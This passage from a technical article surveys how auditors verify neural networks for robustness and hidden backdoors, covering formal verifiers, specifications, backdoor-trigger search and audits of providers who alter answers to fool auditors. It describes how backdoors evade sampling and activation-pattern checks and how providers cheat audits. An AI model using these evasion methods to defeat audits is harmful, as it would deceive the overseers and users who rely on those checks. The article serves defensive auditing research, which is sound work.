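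The separate check is needed because the ranges at the intermediate layer are somewhat too wide, so the suspicious point may not correspond to any real input. BaVerLy also learns during the run which group size yields the most proofs per second, and this alone made it 2.5 times faster. On networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, BaVerLy was on average 2.3 times as fast as checking the balls one by one. In the best case it was 4.1 times as fast and cut the total time from 24 hours to 6.

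BaVerLy is sound and complete, so its verdict on each ball is as reliable as a separate certificate, even if the network's builder is malicious. Such a builder could probably slow BaVerLy down, because solving time can grow exponentially with the number of neurons that are active in one part of a ball and inactive in another, but the verdicts would still be correct.

Certifying 4.1 times as many balls hardly improves coverage, raising the certified volume in the MNIST example from about 10⁻⁵⁴⁴ to about 10⁻⁵⁴³. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen say that balls the verifier has not checked have no guarantee. They regard test-set results as a way to compare the robustness of networks.

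They also describe an older idea, shared certificates, which does extend proofs to new inputs. The verifier first analyses several thousand balls around training inputs and generalises the intermediate results into templates. A template is a region at an inner layer from which the rest of the network always produces the same class. If the ranges for a new ball fall inside a template, the proof is complete and the verifier can stop early. A template therefore covers every input that the early layers map into it, however different the pixels. Building the templates takes hours, and the verifier must still begin the analysis of each new ball. The more serious problem for an auditor is that if a trigger makes the early layers map a loan application that should be rejected into a template for approval, the application gets a valid certificate for the wrong answer.

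### An average over random noise

Mu and Lim go the other way and give up certainty inside the ball in exchange for a claim about inputs that nobody has tested. Draw an input x with its correct label y, then draw x′ at random from the ε-ball around x. Their measure, tower robustness, is the probability that the network assigns x′ the label y:

E[ P( f(x′) = y given ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ) ],

where E is the average over inputs and labels. (The name comes from the tower law, a rule of probability about averages of averages.)

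To estimate it, they take each test image, draw random points from its ball, and apply the exact test to decide whether the share of wrong answers in the ball is at most κ, with an error probability of at most α. If a share A of the images pass, tower robustness is at least

(1 − κ) · (A − α) / (1 + α).

They applied this to six models on the 10,000 test images of both MNIST and CIFAR-10, with ℓ∞ radii of 0.1 and 8/255. The best lower bound on CIFAR-10 was just over 90.6 percent, and the next best was slightly above 80. The bound depends heavily on κ and α. With the default of 0.1 for both, it cannot exceed 73.6 percent even if every image passes, so the 90.6 figure must come from smaller values. The formula also treats A as exact, although A is estimated from a sample. With 10,000 images, this adds at most about one percentage point of uncertainty.

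Certified accuracy is a lower bound on tower robustness, since a certified ball around a correctly classified input contains no wrong answers. But high tower robustness does not imply high certified accuracy, so the measure fails against a malicious builder. Suppose that the ball around every input contains a flaw that takes up a tenth of the ball's width in each of ten coordinates. The flaw fills 10⁻¹⁰ of each ball, so tower robustness falls by one part in ten billion, and no feasible number of random draws will reveal the difference. Yet no input has a certificate, and anyone who knows the ten coordinates can alter any decision with a change smaller than ε. The "global" in the title refers to the whole population of inputs, and the guarantee is an average over that population and over random noise. This makes it a sensible measure for random errors, such as those from a noisy camera sensor,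 but not for changes that an attacker chooses.

### Public and secret audit inputs

The 3/n bound assumes that the auditor draws inputs independently of the network. A builder who knows the audit inputs in advance can break this assumption by training the network to behave well on those inputs. In that case, ten thousand passes on a public test set do not limit the failure rate on other inputs. Public sets are still useful for comparing networks because anyone can repeat the measurement.

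An auditor who has the weights can make the test inputs independent of the network again with little effort. The auditor first takes delivery of the network, then draws inputs from a source the builder does not control and runs the verifier on the auditor's own machines. By then, the builder can no longer change anything. If the builder learns which inputs failed and sends a corrected network, the auditor needs a new sample.

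Secrecy is much harder to arrange if the provider keeps the network and only answers queries, because the provider can then treat the auditor differently from everyone else. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) cites a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Meta monitored which keywords Japanese regulators used to search its public ad library for scam advertisements, ran the same searches itself, and deleted the advertisements it found. The library then looked clean to the regulators, even though Meta had not filtered it systematically.

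Two recent papers give guarantees for audits of this kind. Both measure fairness by the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups in the share of people who get the favourable answer. In both, the provider's model has too large a gap, and the provider changes some answers during the audit to hide it.

Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, represent the auditor's knowledge of plausible answers as a set of models that an honest provider might be using. The auditor flags any provider whose answers fit none of these models. If the provider knows the set, the audit is worthless, because the provider can answer the auditor's queries with a fair model from the set and keep using the old model for everyone else. The set must contain a fair model, since otherwise the auditor could declare the provider unfair without querying it.

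They therefore recommend that the auditor keep a private set of labelled examples and flag the provider if its answers differ from the labels by more than a threshold τ. If every model within the threshold is equally likely, the probability of catching a provider who makes the smallest change that removes the gap depends on the size of the audit set and on δ/τ, where δ is the distance from the auditor's labels to the nearest perfectly fair set of answers. Detection is certain when δ equals τ. The probability of detection is zero when the labels themselves are perfectly fair (δ = 0), because fair answers then look like what the auditor expects.

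In experiments on US census data and photographs of celebrities, providers could hide 10 to 20 percentage points of a gap, often all of it. When Garcia Bourrée and colleagues raised the number of audit queries from 100 to 5,000, the gap that a provider could hide without detection shrank to zero in one of the four settings, recognising whether a person is smiling, but some of it remained in the other three. Recognising smiles is easy and good models agree closely on it, so the auditor can set a tight threshold.

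Godinot and colleagues hide the queries themselves. The auditor and the provider agree on a large candidate set, and the provider labels all of it and commits to the answers cryptographically. The auditor then fetches the answers for a random subset by private information retrieval, a technique for reading entries from a database without revealing which ones. This costs little: about 28 milliseconds of computation per query for a database of 128 mebibytes. Among the queries are k "canaries", whose true answers the auditor already knows from another source. If the provider changes m of the n answers, and a canary goes unrecognised with probability q, the chance of catching the provider is

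1 − (1 − q · m/n)ᵏ.

Without this protection, cheating is easy. To hide one percentage point of unfairness in an audit of 400 queries with groups of equal size, a provider needs to change only two answers. With hidden queries, n in the formula becomes the size of the candidate set, and the provider has to change answers throughout that set. The table shows three of the seven settings that Godinot and colleagues computed, for a provider who wants to hide half of its gap from an auditor with 50 canaries:

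| Data and groups | Answers changed, queries known | Answers changed, queries hidden | Chance of detection, queries known | Chance of detection, queries hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal risk scores, by race | 39 | 156 | 67.9% | 90.0% |
| Credit card defaults, by gender | 38 | 152 | 20.2% | 36.4% |
| Hate speech on Twitter, by language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The number of changed answers roughly quadruples. It doubles once because the candidate set is twice as large as the audit set, which leaves the fraction of changed answers, and hence the chance of detection, unchanged. It roughly doubles again because a provider who cannot see the sample needs a safety margin against an unlucky draw. The theorem behind these figures gives a number of changes that is enough to pass with a chosen probability, here 80 percent. It does not show that a provider who makes fewer changes will fail,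 and a provider willing to accept a higher risk of failing could change fewer answers. In all seven settings, the theorem requires a gap below zero, which is impossible, so the figures describe a provider who removes the whole gap.

Hiding the queries helps in these audits because a demographic parity gap is an average over many people, so the provider must change a noticeable fraction of the answers to falsify it. A backdoored network, however, gives its normal answer to every ordinary query, so m is zero and the formula gives a detection probability of zero for any number of canaries. The private labels of Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also fail to detect the backdoor, since a backdoored network can agree with them as well as a network without a backdoor does.

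If a trigger occurs in one in a million ordinary applications, a secret sample of 10,000 has about a 1 percent chance of including one, and the auditor must still notice that the answer is wrong. A trigger that never occurs in ordinary data will not be in the sample, whether or not the sample is secret.

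## Choosing the specification

A verifier can only prove the statement that the auditor gives it. That statement is the specification, a set of inputs together with a requirement on the network's outputs for them. Jin, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *AutoSpec*, write it as

for all x: φ_X(x) ⇒ φ_Y(F(x)),

where φ_X picks out the inputs and φ_Y states which outputs are acceptable. In local robustness, φ_X is a ball around one input and φ_Y requires the same class throughout. The auditor can change the distance measure, the radius, the kind of alteration and the required output, or give up balls altogether.

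### The distance measure

Experiments on images usually allow every pixel to change by up to the same amount. This makes little sense for a loan application, whose fields have different units. If a bank rescales income (0–200,000 dollars) and age (18–98 years) to the range 0–1, an ℓ∞ ball with ε = 0.1 lets income change by up to 20,000 dollars and age by up to eight years.

The bank can give each field its own range instead. On a 20,000-dollar application, it might let the amount vary from 19,950 to 20,050 dollars and hold everything else fixed. Such a set of ranges is called a box, and Jin and colleagues note that verifiers handle boxes efficiently. If the proof succeeds, Snoogle's trick with the last digits of the amount cannot work on this application within that range. Snoogle could still tie the trigger to the address, or to a change of 100 dollars.

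For photographs, no standard distance matches what people see. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced the goldfinch in a picture with a pineapple, which changed the image by 19 in ℓ2 distance. Random noise of the same ℓ2 size is invisible. A network whose output stays the same under all changes of that size gets the pineapple wrong. A certificate with a smaller radius leaves some invisible changes unchecked.

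The auditor cannot expect to find a distance without this flaw. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. With such a distance, the auditor could classify any new input perfectly by giving it the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. Finding an aligned distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification task.

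### The radius

A larger ε excludes larger triggers, so it is tempting to pick the largest radius that the verifier can manage. But at some distance from x the right answer changes. Tramèr and colleagues write this distance as

ε\*(x) = the smallest ‖Δ‖ for which x + Δ truly belongs to another class.

If ε is larger than ε\*(x), the ball of radius ε around x contains an input x₂ whose true class differs from that of x. If the network classifies x correctly and has a certificate of radius ε there, the certificate proves that it misclassifies x₂. Tramèr and colleagues call x₂ an invariance-based adversarial example, because the network keeps the same label where a person would change it. In an ordinary adversarial example, the network changes its answer even though the true class is the same.

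To make such examples from MNIST digits, they took a test image, found the closest training image of another digit (after small rotations and shifts), and altered the test image towards it as far as the radius allowed. They also altered 50 images by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled the altered images, mixed with unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70 percent of the labellers chose the same new digit.

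| Permitted change | Made by | Share of images that got a new label from people |
|---|---|---|
| Few pixels (ℓ0; median 25 in successful cases) | Program | 55% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

The ℓ0 result matters for small patches. An ℓ0 certificate for 16 pixels would cover Lorenz and colleagues' white square, but changing a few more pixels is enough to turn some digits into others. In one example, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5.

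Tramèr and colleagues also tested a published network with a certified accuracy of 87 percent at ε = 0.4. On the 100 images that the program had altered within that radius, the network gave the original label 96 percent of the time, which is consistent with its certificates. Its labels matched those of the human labellers on only 63 percent of these images (the paper's introduction gives 60), so many of the certificates, though valid, guarantee a wrong answer. On the 50 images altered by hand, the labels matched 12 percent of the time.

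Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) had already reported the 55 and 21 percent figures in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. On the successful examples, robust networks agreed with the new human label less than 58 percent of the time for ℓ0 and less than 5 percent for ℓ∞. The same five researchers wrote both papers and appear to have used the same human study, so the second paper is not an independent replication. The number of images is also small.

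A network can ignore such large changes and still score well on the test set. Jacobsen and colleagues describe a classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white. Rounding removes most small changes, which makes the classifier very robust in ℓ∞, but a 1 and a 4 that look quite different to a person can become identical. Tramèr and colleagues add that MNIST contains misleading shortcuts. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is a fairly good predictor of the digit 8 and remains predictive under changes of 0.4, although it has little to do with what makes an 8.

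A malicious builder benefits from a radius that is too large. If the contract requires certificates at ε = 0.4, the network has to misclassify some altered digits, and the builder can blame the contract for any such error.

#### How far apart the classes are

Some limits on the radius follow from the data. If two images of different classes are less than 2ε apart, their ε-balls overlap, and the network cannot give an image in the overlap both classes. At least one of the two therefore has no certificate for its correct class. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between training images of different classes in four collections. Half of that distance is the largest radius at which all the training images could have certificates for their correct classes:

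| Collection | ε usual in experiments | Smallest distance between classes | Half of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

For the last two datasets, Yang and colleagues left out a few duplicates and very noisy images. One SVHN image, for example, appears twice with different labels, which would make the distance between classes zero.

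They also prove that a suitable classifier exists. If all classes are at least 2r apart, assigning each input to the nearest class is correct on all the data and stays correct within distance r. Moving an input by r changes its distance to each class by at most r. The distance to the correct class starts at 0 and the distance to every other class starts at 2r or more, so no other class can become closer than the correct one. A supplier whose network is fragile at the usual radii therefore cannot blame the closeness of the classes in these datasets.

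For MNIST, 0.369 is an upper limit on the radius, and the sensible radius is lower. The human study found that even at ε = 0.3, about a fifth of the images could be turned into another digit. The distances between classes don't reflect these altered digits because the dataset doesn't contain them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that standard datasets are quite clean and rarely contain images that look like another class. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out another limit of such measurements, which is that even where the classes are well separated, an example can lie closer to another class than to the rest of its own.

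An auditor can repeat the test by hand on the network's own task by taking fifty inputs, having somebody who knows the subject alter them within the proposed radius, and checking whether the right answer changes. If it often does, the radius is too large. A smaller radius leaves larger triggers unchecked, so the auditor has to deal with those by other means.

### The kind of change

The auditor can name a particular change and allow much more of it, instead of allowing every change up to a certain size. The simplest case is brightness, where the specification covers the images x + b, with b a single number added to every pixel and the result cut off at black and white. These images form a line through the input space, whereas a ball extends in all 784 directions. With b = 0.5, the black background of an MNIST digit turns mid-grey and the white strokes stay white, so the digit remains legible.

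Rotation also has one parameter, the angle. Turning a digit by a few degrees moves the edges of its strokes, so some pixels go from nearly black to nearly white. An ℓ∞ ball would need a radius close to 1 to include the rotated image. A specification for rotation covers only the images produced by turning x by up to, say, 10 degrees. These images lie on a curve, so the verifier has to enclose short pieces of the curve in simpler shapes and check each piece.

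A patch specification lets the pixels in a small square take any value and keeps the rest fixed. A 4 × 4 square has 25 × 25 = 625 possible positions on an MNIST image, and the verifier has to check all of them for each image.

If these proofs succeed for an image, a builder cannot use those changes as triggers on it. The builder can still use other changes, such as a blur or a slight shift, and combinations of changes that were only checked separately. For example, a proof for rotation and another for pixel noise do not cover an image that is both rotated and noisy.

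### The required output

The usual requirement, that the predicted class stays the same, permits stable errors, where the network gives the same wrong class throughout the ball. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) notes that evidence of robustness cannot directly support a claim of reliability unless the required output is the true label. An auditor who has labels should therefore require the correct class throughout the ball. Yang and colleagues call a classifier that meets this requirement "astute" at that input. The builder can then no longer hide a stable error at any labelled input. If the radius is too large, however, both requirements demand the old label for inputs whose true class has changed.

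Some inputs have more than one reasonable label, so requiring a single class can produce false alarms. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on MNIST networks and checked whether its counterexamples were real errors. In place of a human expert, they used nine other classifiers and accepted any label that at least three of them gave. By this standard, 190 of the 3,320 counterexamples in their six MNIST runs, or 5.7 percent, were false alarms. They report 6.9 percent, which matches the result for a single network at a single radius. Checking that network's counterexamples by hand raised the number of false alarms from 48 to 79 out of 695, or 11.4 percent. The paper gives 12.86 percent, which does not match its counts.

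The changed requirement lets the network predict, within the ball, any label that the other classifiers accept for the original image. If both 1 and 7 are acceptable for an image, a malicious builder can add a trigger that changes the network's answer from 7 to 1 and still pass the check. On a cheque, that change could be worth a lot of money. The other classifiers must also come from someone other than the builder.

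For a network that outputs a number, such as an interest rate, the requirement can be a range. The auditor might demand that the rate stay within half a percentage point of its original value throughout the ball. This rules out triggers inside the ball that cause a larger change but permits smaller ones, so a builder could still give certain customers a discount of 0.4 points.

### Patterns of active neurons

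To replace balls with patterns of active neurons, Geng and colleagues extract a pattern for each class from the network and its training data:

1. Run all the training images of the class through the network, and count for each neuron how often it is active, meaning that its value is above zero.
2. If a neuron is active for at least a share δ of the images, the pattern requires it to be active. If it is inactive for at least a share δ, the pattern requires it to be inactive.
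3. The pattern leaves all other neurons free.

A verifier then tries to prove that the network assigns the class to every input that follows the pattern, however far it is from any training image. The verifier replaces max(0, z) with z for each neuron that must be active, adding the condition z ≥ 0, and with 0 for each neuron that must be inactive. This removes many of the case distinctions that slow verification.

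With δ = 0.99, the proof succeeded for the digit 1 over the entire input space, and 959 of the 1,135 test images of that digit (84 percent) follow the pattern. The paper's abstract reads as if this 84 percent applied to all of MNIST. Adding up the counts for all ten digits gives 78 percent. Another 24 test images follow the pattern of a digit other than their label. With δ = 1, the pattern covers 99 percent of the images of the digit 1, but it is too loose to exclude most other classes, even within a ball of radius 0.2.

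Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, enlarge the patterns. Their program goes through the neurons of a pattern, frees one at a time, and runs the verifier again. If the proof still succeeds, the neuron stays free. For the digit 1, this reduced the pattern from 745 neurons to 491 and raised its coverage of test images from 70.1 to 98.6 percent. (The starting figure is well below the 84 percent of 2022, although δ was the same.)

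They also show results for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, in which a neural network recommends one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. For one kind of encounter, they measured how much of the region belonging to "weak left" each specification covers:

| Specification | Share of the region covered |
|---|---|
| Balls around three reference points | 4.23% |
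| A separate pattern for each of the three points | 7.64% |
| One common pattern from the three points | 10.61% |
| Pattern from data in the whole region | 26.36% |
| The same, after freeing neurons | 32.43% |

Patterns cover far more than balls, though the best one still leaves two thirds of the region open.

Neither paper applies the method to a malicious builder, and there it has a basic weakness. A pattern extracted from the suspect network describes that network, flaws included. Take the one-dimensional loan network with the score x − 0.32, which wrongly approves everyone between 0.32 and 0.5. The builder can construct it from two neurons:

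u = ReLU(x − 0.32), v = ReLU(0.32 − x), score = u − v.

For applicants near 0.8, u is active and v is inactive, and for applicants near 0.2 it is the other way round. If all the data lie near these values, the two patterns cover it. The verifier then correctly proves that every input with u active and v inactive gets approved. But this pattern includes all the applicants between 0.32 and 0.5, whom the bank should reject. Together, the patterns still cover all the data and have valid proofs, just as they would if the builder had used the correct threshold of 0.5.

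Freeing neurons can make this worse. The program keeps every enlargement for which the suspect network still predicts the same class, so it also includes inputs that the network misclassifies.

The 2024 paper reports that on VGG-19, an image network too large for the verifier to handle, none of the adversarial examples from two standard attacks followed the pattern of its original class. But those attacks were not designed to follow the pattern, whereas a builder who controls the weights can train the network so that triggered inputs activate the same neurons as ordinary members of the target class.

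### Specifications learned from data

The weakness disappears if the specification comes from a source that the builder does not control. Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, use a generative model, a second network that turns random numbers into realistic images. They train one generator G_c for each class c, so the correct label of each generated image is known in advance. Their requirement for a classifier f is

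P( f(G_c(z′)) = c for all z′ with ‖z′ − z‖ ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where z is the random input to the generator and δ is the permitted failure rate. The ball is now around z and not around an image. A small change in z usually produces a slightly different digit, perhaps with another slant or stroke, and the pixels may change by much more than an ordinary ball allows.

Estimating this probability takes tens of thousands of verifier runs, each lasting up to a few minutes, which was too slow for comparing several classifiers. Fijalkow and Gupta therefore searched for counterexamples, which are pairs of random inputs within ε of each other whose images the classifier puts in different classes. Both of their search programs found such pairs in less than a minute. In a separate experiment, they left out the ε-ball and estimated how often f is correct on generated images. Three classifiers that got about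 99.8 percent of the MNIST test images right scored between 92.8 and 93.8 percent on images from generators trained on rotated, sheared and shifted digits. Some of the shortfall may come from the generated images, since five people who looked at 100 of them could identify only 96 correctly.

An auditor can train the generators on data that the builder has never seen. This exposes a builder whose network makes stable errors on many ordinary-looking images. Neither this nor sampling ordinary images exposes a rare backdoor, because the requirement tolerates a share δ of failures and Fijalkow and Gupta put the precision of 10,000 samples at about one percentage point.

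Jin and colleagues' program, AutoSpec, generates rules from labelled data. It trains a decision tree, which splits the input space using tests such as whether income is above a certain value. Each branch ends in a box, and the labels of the data in that box determine the permitted outputs. In the one-dimensional example, data near 0.2 and 0.8 would lead to a split at about 0.5, with the rules "reject up to 0.5" and "approve above 0.5". A verifier that checks the first rule finds the hidden bump between 0.32 and 0.38 because the rule also covers the empty space between the data points.

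However, the split falls at 0.5 only by luck. If the data were near 0.2 and 0.9, the split would be at about 0.55, and the honest network would violate the first rule. The auditor therefore has to judge whether a counterexample shows a fault in the network or in the rule. When inputs have hundreds of pixels, most of each box is far from any data, so the rules there are guesses.

AutoSpec's guarantee for each rule is weaker than it looks. Jin and colleagues calculate a rule's error rate by counting the labelled examples that fall in its box and break the rule, then dividing by N, the total number of labelled examples. With N = 50,000, they state with 95 percent confidence that the true accuracy is at most 0.55 percentage points below the measured one. But N includes all the examples outside the box. If a box contains one example in a thousand and its rule is wrong for all of them, the rule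 still has an accuracy of 99.9 percent. The formula also assumes that the rule was fixed before anyone saw the data, but AutoSpec derives the rules from the same examples. An auditor should count errors among fresh examples inside each box. The rules themselves may also be unreliable if the builder supplied the labelled data.

### Rules from knowledge of the task

An auditor can avoid both the network and the data by writing rules from knowledge of the task. Katz, Barrett and colleagues, who introduced the verifier Reluplex in 2017, used it to check rules of this kind for ACAS Xu. One of them covers an intruder that is directly ahead and flying towards the drone:

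- The distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet.
- The intruder's bearing is within 0.06 radians, or about 3.4 degrees, of straight ahead.
- The two headings are almost exactly opposite.
- The drone flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

For all such inputs, the network must not recommend "clear of conflict". At these speeds, the aircraft would meet in less than a second, so the rule is right regardless of the network's outputs or training data. A proof covers every combination of values in the box, so the builder cannot hide a trigger there that makes the network output "clear of conflict", however rare the combination of speeds and angles that activates it.

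The same builder could place the trigger at 2,000 feet, outside the box. Inside the box, the network could still recommend turning the wrong way, because the rule excludes only one of the five advisories.

The bank could write a similar rule that rejects any application for more than twenty times the applicant's annual income. The rule is a simple inequality between two fields and holds for all ages and addresses. If the network satisfies it, Snoogle cannot sell approvals for applications above that limit but can still sell them to applicants whose cases need judgement, because the bank has no simple rule for those cases.

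Jin and colleagues warn that handwritten rules tend to cover only limited parts of the input space and can be ambiguous or wrong in unusual cases. Writing such rules for images is hardly feasible. Geng and colleagues observed in 2022 that describing by hand which images show a 7 is no easier than programming the classifier by hand, and people train networks to avoid doing that.

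## Checking for a stated class of triggers

An auditor who cannot specify which images show a 7 can still specify what a trigger might look like, such as a 3-by-3-pixel square that an attacker pastes into the same place on every image. The specification has to cover many inputs jointly, because a typical backdoor has one trigger that makes the network assign almost any input to one class.

### One trigger for many inputs

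Write x ⊕ S for the input x with the trigger S pasted onto it, T for a list of inputs, and t for the class the attacker wants. Local robustness to such triggers, at every input in the list, means

for every x in T and every S: f(x ⊕ S) = f(x).

A backdoor that always works means

there is an S such that for every x in T: f(x ⊕ S) = t,

and so its absence means

for every S there is an x in T with f(x ⊕ S) ≠ t.

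Robustness requires that no trigger change the network's answer on any input, while absence requires only that each trigger fail on at least one input, which can be different for each trigger. A network can therefore pass the absence check even if every image in T has its own patch that changes the answer.

The question becomes harder if the trigger has to work on all possible inputs instead of a finite list. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that this version is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for ReLU networks, one level above the NP-complete problems. One can check a guessed counterexample to local robustness by running the network on it, but checking a guessed trigger requires proving something about every input that carries it, which is itself a hard verification problem. With a finite list, one can check the trigger by running the network on each input with the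 trigger added. The patch verifiers below all use finite lists or samples, so their results hold only for those inputs or for the population they come from.

### Proving that no small patch works

Pham and Sun's *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) presents what they call the first formal method for proving a network free of backdoors. Their trigger is a rectangle of pixels that replaces part of the image, at the same position in every image. The auditor chooses the rectangle's size, a target class t and a success rate θ, and the method tries to prove that no such trigger makes the network classify a share θ or more of the images as t.

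The core routine takes K images and tries to show that no patch works on all of them:

1. It picks a position for the patch. A 3 × 3 patch has 26 × 26 = 676 possible positions on an MNIST image.
2. For each image, it leaves the nine pixels under the patch free. Bound propagation then yields linear inequalities that the network's true outputs always satisfy. The routine adds the condition that t gets the highest score.
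3. If the inequalities for one image have no solution, no patch at this position sends that image to t, and the routine goes on to the next position.
4. Otherwise, it combines the inequalities for all K images, using the same nine variables for the patch in each. If the combined system has no solution, no patch at this position works on all K images.
5. If there may be a solution, the routine searches for a real trigger, because loose bounds can produce a solution that does not work on the network itself.

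The routine returns "safe" if it rules out every position, "unsafe" if it finds a trigger that works on all K images, and "unknown" otherwise.

Real backdoor triggers sometimes fail, and Pham and Sun use sampling to allow for this. A trigger with a success rate of at least θ works on all of K random images with a probability of at least θᴷ. Call a set of images safe if no trigger works on all of them. If a trigger with that success rate exists, a random set of K images is safe with a probability of at most 1 − θᴷ, which is 41 percent for θ = 0.9 and K = 5. The program repeatedly draws five random images and runs the routine on them. If it proves clearly more than 41 percent of these sets safe, it reports that no such trigger exists.

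Random testing failed because the auditor had to hit a triggered input by luck. Here, the program draws ordinary images and the routine checks every possible patch on them, so it doesn't matter how rarely the trigger occurs in ordinary data.

The program uses a sequential test to decide when it has enough evidence. In Pham and Sun's example, a network with three hidden layers of ten neurons, the program needed 95 sets to clear target class 0. With their settings, the test cannot stop before 95 sets, so the routine must have proved every set safe. Class 2 took 188 sets, and the test's formula implies that the routine failed to prove 55 of them safe.

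Apart from an error probability of about 1 percent, "safe" means that no 3 × 3 patch sends 90 percent or more of the MNIST test images to class t. Strictly, the 1 percent applies only to triggers with a success rate above 90.3 percent, because the test does not control the error in a small zone just below that rate. A network can also be declared "safe" and still have a trigger that works on 85 percent of images. An auditor can lower the threshold θ, but at θ = 0.5 the routine would have to prove more than 97 percent of the sets safe.

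Pham and Sun tested 51 MNIST networks trained on clean data, most of them with 10 to 50 neurons per layer. In one experiment, they ran only the core routine on the first 100 test images, with each of the ten classes as the target. It proved 455 of the 510 combinations of network and class safe, or 89 percent, and reached no proof for the other 55. The proofs are limited because a patch that fails on a single image already counts as harmless. Each run used roughly 90 images, because it excluded those that the network misclassified or already assigned to the target class. A trigger with a 95 percent success rate would work on all 90 randomly chosen images only about 1 percent of the time.

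The full method was run on six of the small networks. With θ = 0.9 and K = 5, it cleared three networks for all ten classes and a fourth for nine. Runs on the largest tanh network averaged the full ten hours allowed per class in every setting, so apparently none of them finished. In a smaller tanh network with no planted backdoor, the program found two triggers that worked on at least 80 percent of images.

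Pham and Sun also trained 45 networks on data in which a fifth of the images carried a white square. The backdoor worked in 33 of the networks, and the program recovered the exact square from each. But Pham and Sun had first selected images on which the square triggered the backdoor, which an auditor who does not know the trigger cannot do.

### Counterexamples that are triggers

*VPN* (Sun, Usman et al., 2022) uses an ordinary verifier to search directly for a patch. The program picks an image, a position and a target class, then runs the verifier to find pixel values for a patch that makes the network assign the image to that class. If the verifier finds such values, the program pastes the patch onto the other images in the list. A patch that works on all but k of them is the counterexample and a working trigger. Otherwise, the program excludes those exact values and runs the verifier again.

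The patches the method found made two poisoned MNIST networks assign 94.7 to 96.7 percent of test images to the target class. They did not always match the planted square in position or brightness. The same patches worked on 39.9 to 81.1 percent of images in two convolutional networks too complex to verify directly. Sun and colleagues therefore suggest that an auditor train a small network on the same data, find the trigger there and test it on the large one. This requires the real training data, and a malicious builder can hand over a copy without the poisoned images.

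The program also returned a patch for a network trained on clean data, and this patch made the network classify 57.3 percent of images as class 2. As with Pham and Sun's tanh network, a working trigger does not prove that the builder planted it, although an attacker could exploit it either way.

The program returns the verdict "poisoning free" once it has counted more than k images as having no trigger, and it counts an image this way even if the search runs out of time. Timeouts are likely, since a 3 × 3 patch with 256 grey levels has about 4.7 · 10²¹ possible settings and the program excludes them one at a time. An auditor should treat images whose search timed out as undecided.

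*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) searches a broad class of trigger templates without a verifier, using only the network's outputs. It reports almost perfect detection, but a search cannot prove that a network has no such trigger. Proofs remain limited to small networks. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) puts the limit at roughly ten million parameters, beyond which verifiers run out of time or their bounds become too loose.

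### Bounding many inputs together

In *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, Banerjee and Singh (2024) consider universal perturbations δ that are small at every pixel. They take k inputs and prove how many the network still classifies correctly when the worst such δ is added to all of them. If at most m inputs can be misclassified under the same δ, no δ of that size can make the network assign more than m of them to a wrong target class.

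The honest one-dimensional loan network, with the score x − 0.5, shows why the verifier has to consider the inputs together. Take one applicant at 0.45, whom the network rejects, and another at 0.55, whom it approves, and let ε = 0.1. After a common shift δ, the margins of the two correct answers are

0.05 − δ and 0.05 + δ.

Each margin can fall to −0.05, so a verifier that checks the applicants separately has to allow for two wrong decisions. But the two margins always add up to 0.1, so at least one of them is 0.05 or more, and no common shift changes both decisions. More accurate separate bounds would not help, because these are already exact.

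In general, the verifier computes a linear lower bound aᵢ + Lᵢ · δ on the margin of each input i. For any weights λᵢ that are at least 0 and add up to 1, the largest margin is then at least

Σᵢ λᵢ aᵢ − ε · Σⱼ |Σᵢ λᵢ Lᵢ[j]|,

where j runs over the coordinates of the input. In the example, the slopes are −1 and +1, so equal weights cancel them and leave 0.05. Putting all the weight on one applicant gives 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05, as before.

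Banerjee and Singh's verifier, RACoon, also chooses the linear bounds jointly. A ReLU has many valid lower bounds, and the best ones for a single input may not be the best for a group. In their experiments, RACoon raised the provable worst-case accuracy by up to 16.5 percentage points on MNIST and 22 on CIFAR-10, compared with an earlier verifier that linked the runs only through their inputs. Each MNIST group of 20 images took less than 8 seconds, but RACoon does not scale to networks for large photographs.

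Two related verifiers tighten the bounds in other ways. RaVeN also tracks how far each neuron's value can differ between two runs, according to *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). RABBit combines joint bounds with branch and bound over several runs (Suresh, Banerjee and Singh, 2024, *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit*).

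Pham and Sun's routine links the images through the shared patch pixels but computes each image's bounds separately. Refining the bounds jointly would probably let it prove more sets of images safe. A proof against universal perturbations with a small ε does not replace the patch check.

### A detector with a guarantee

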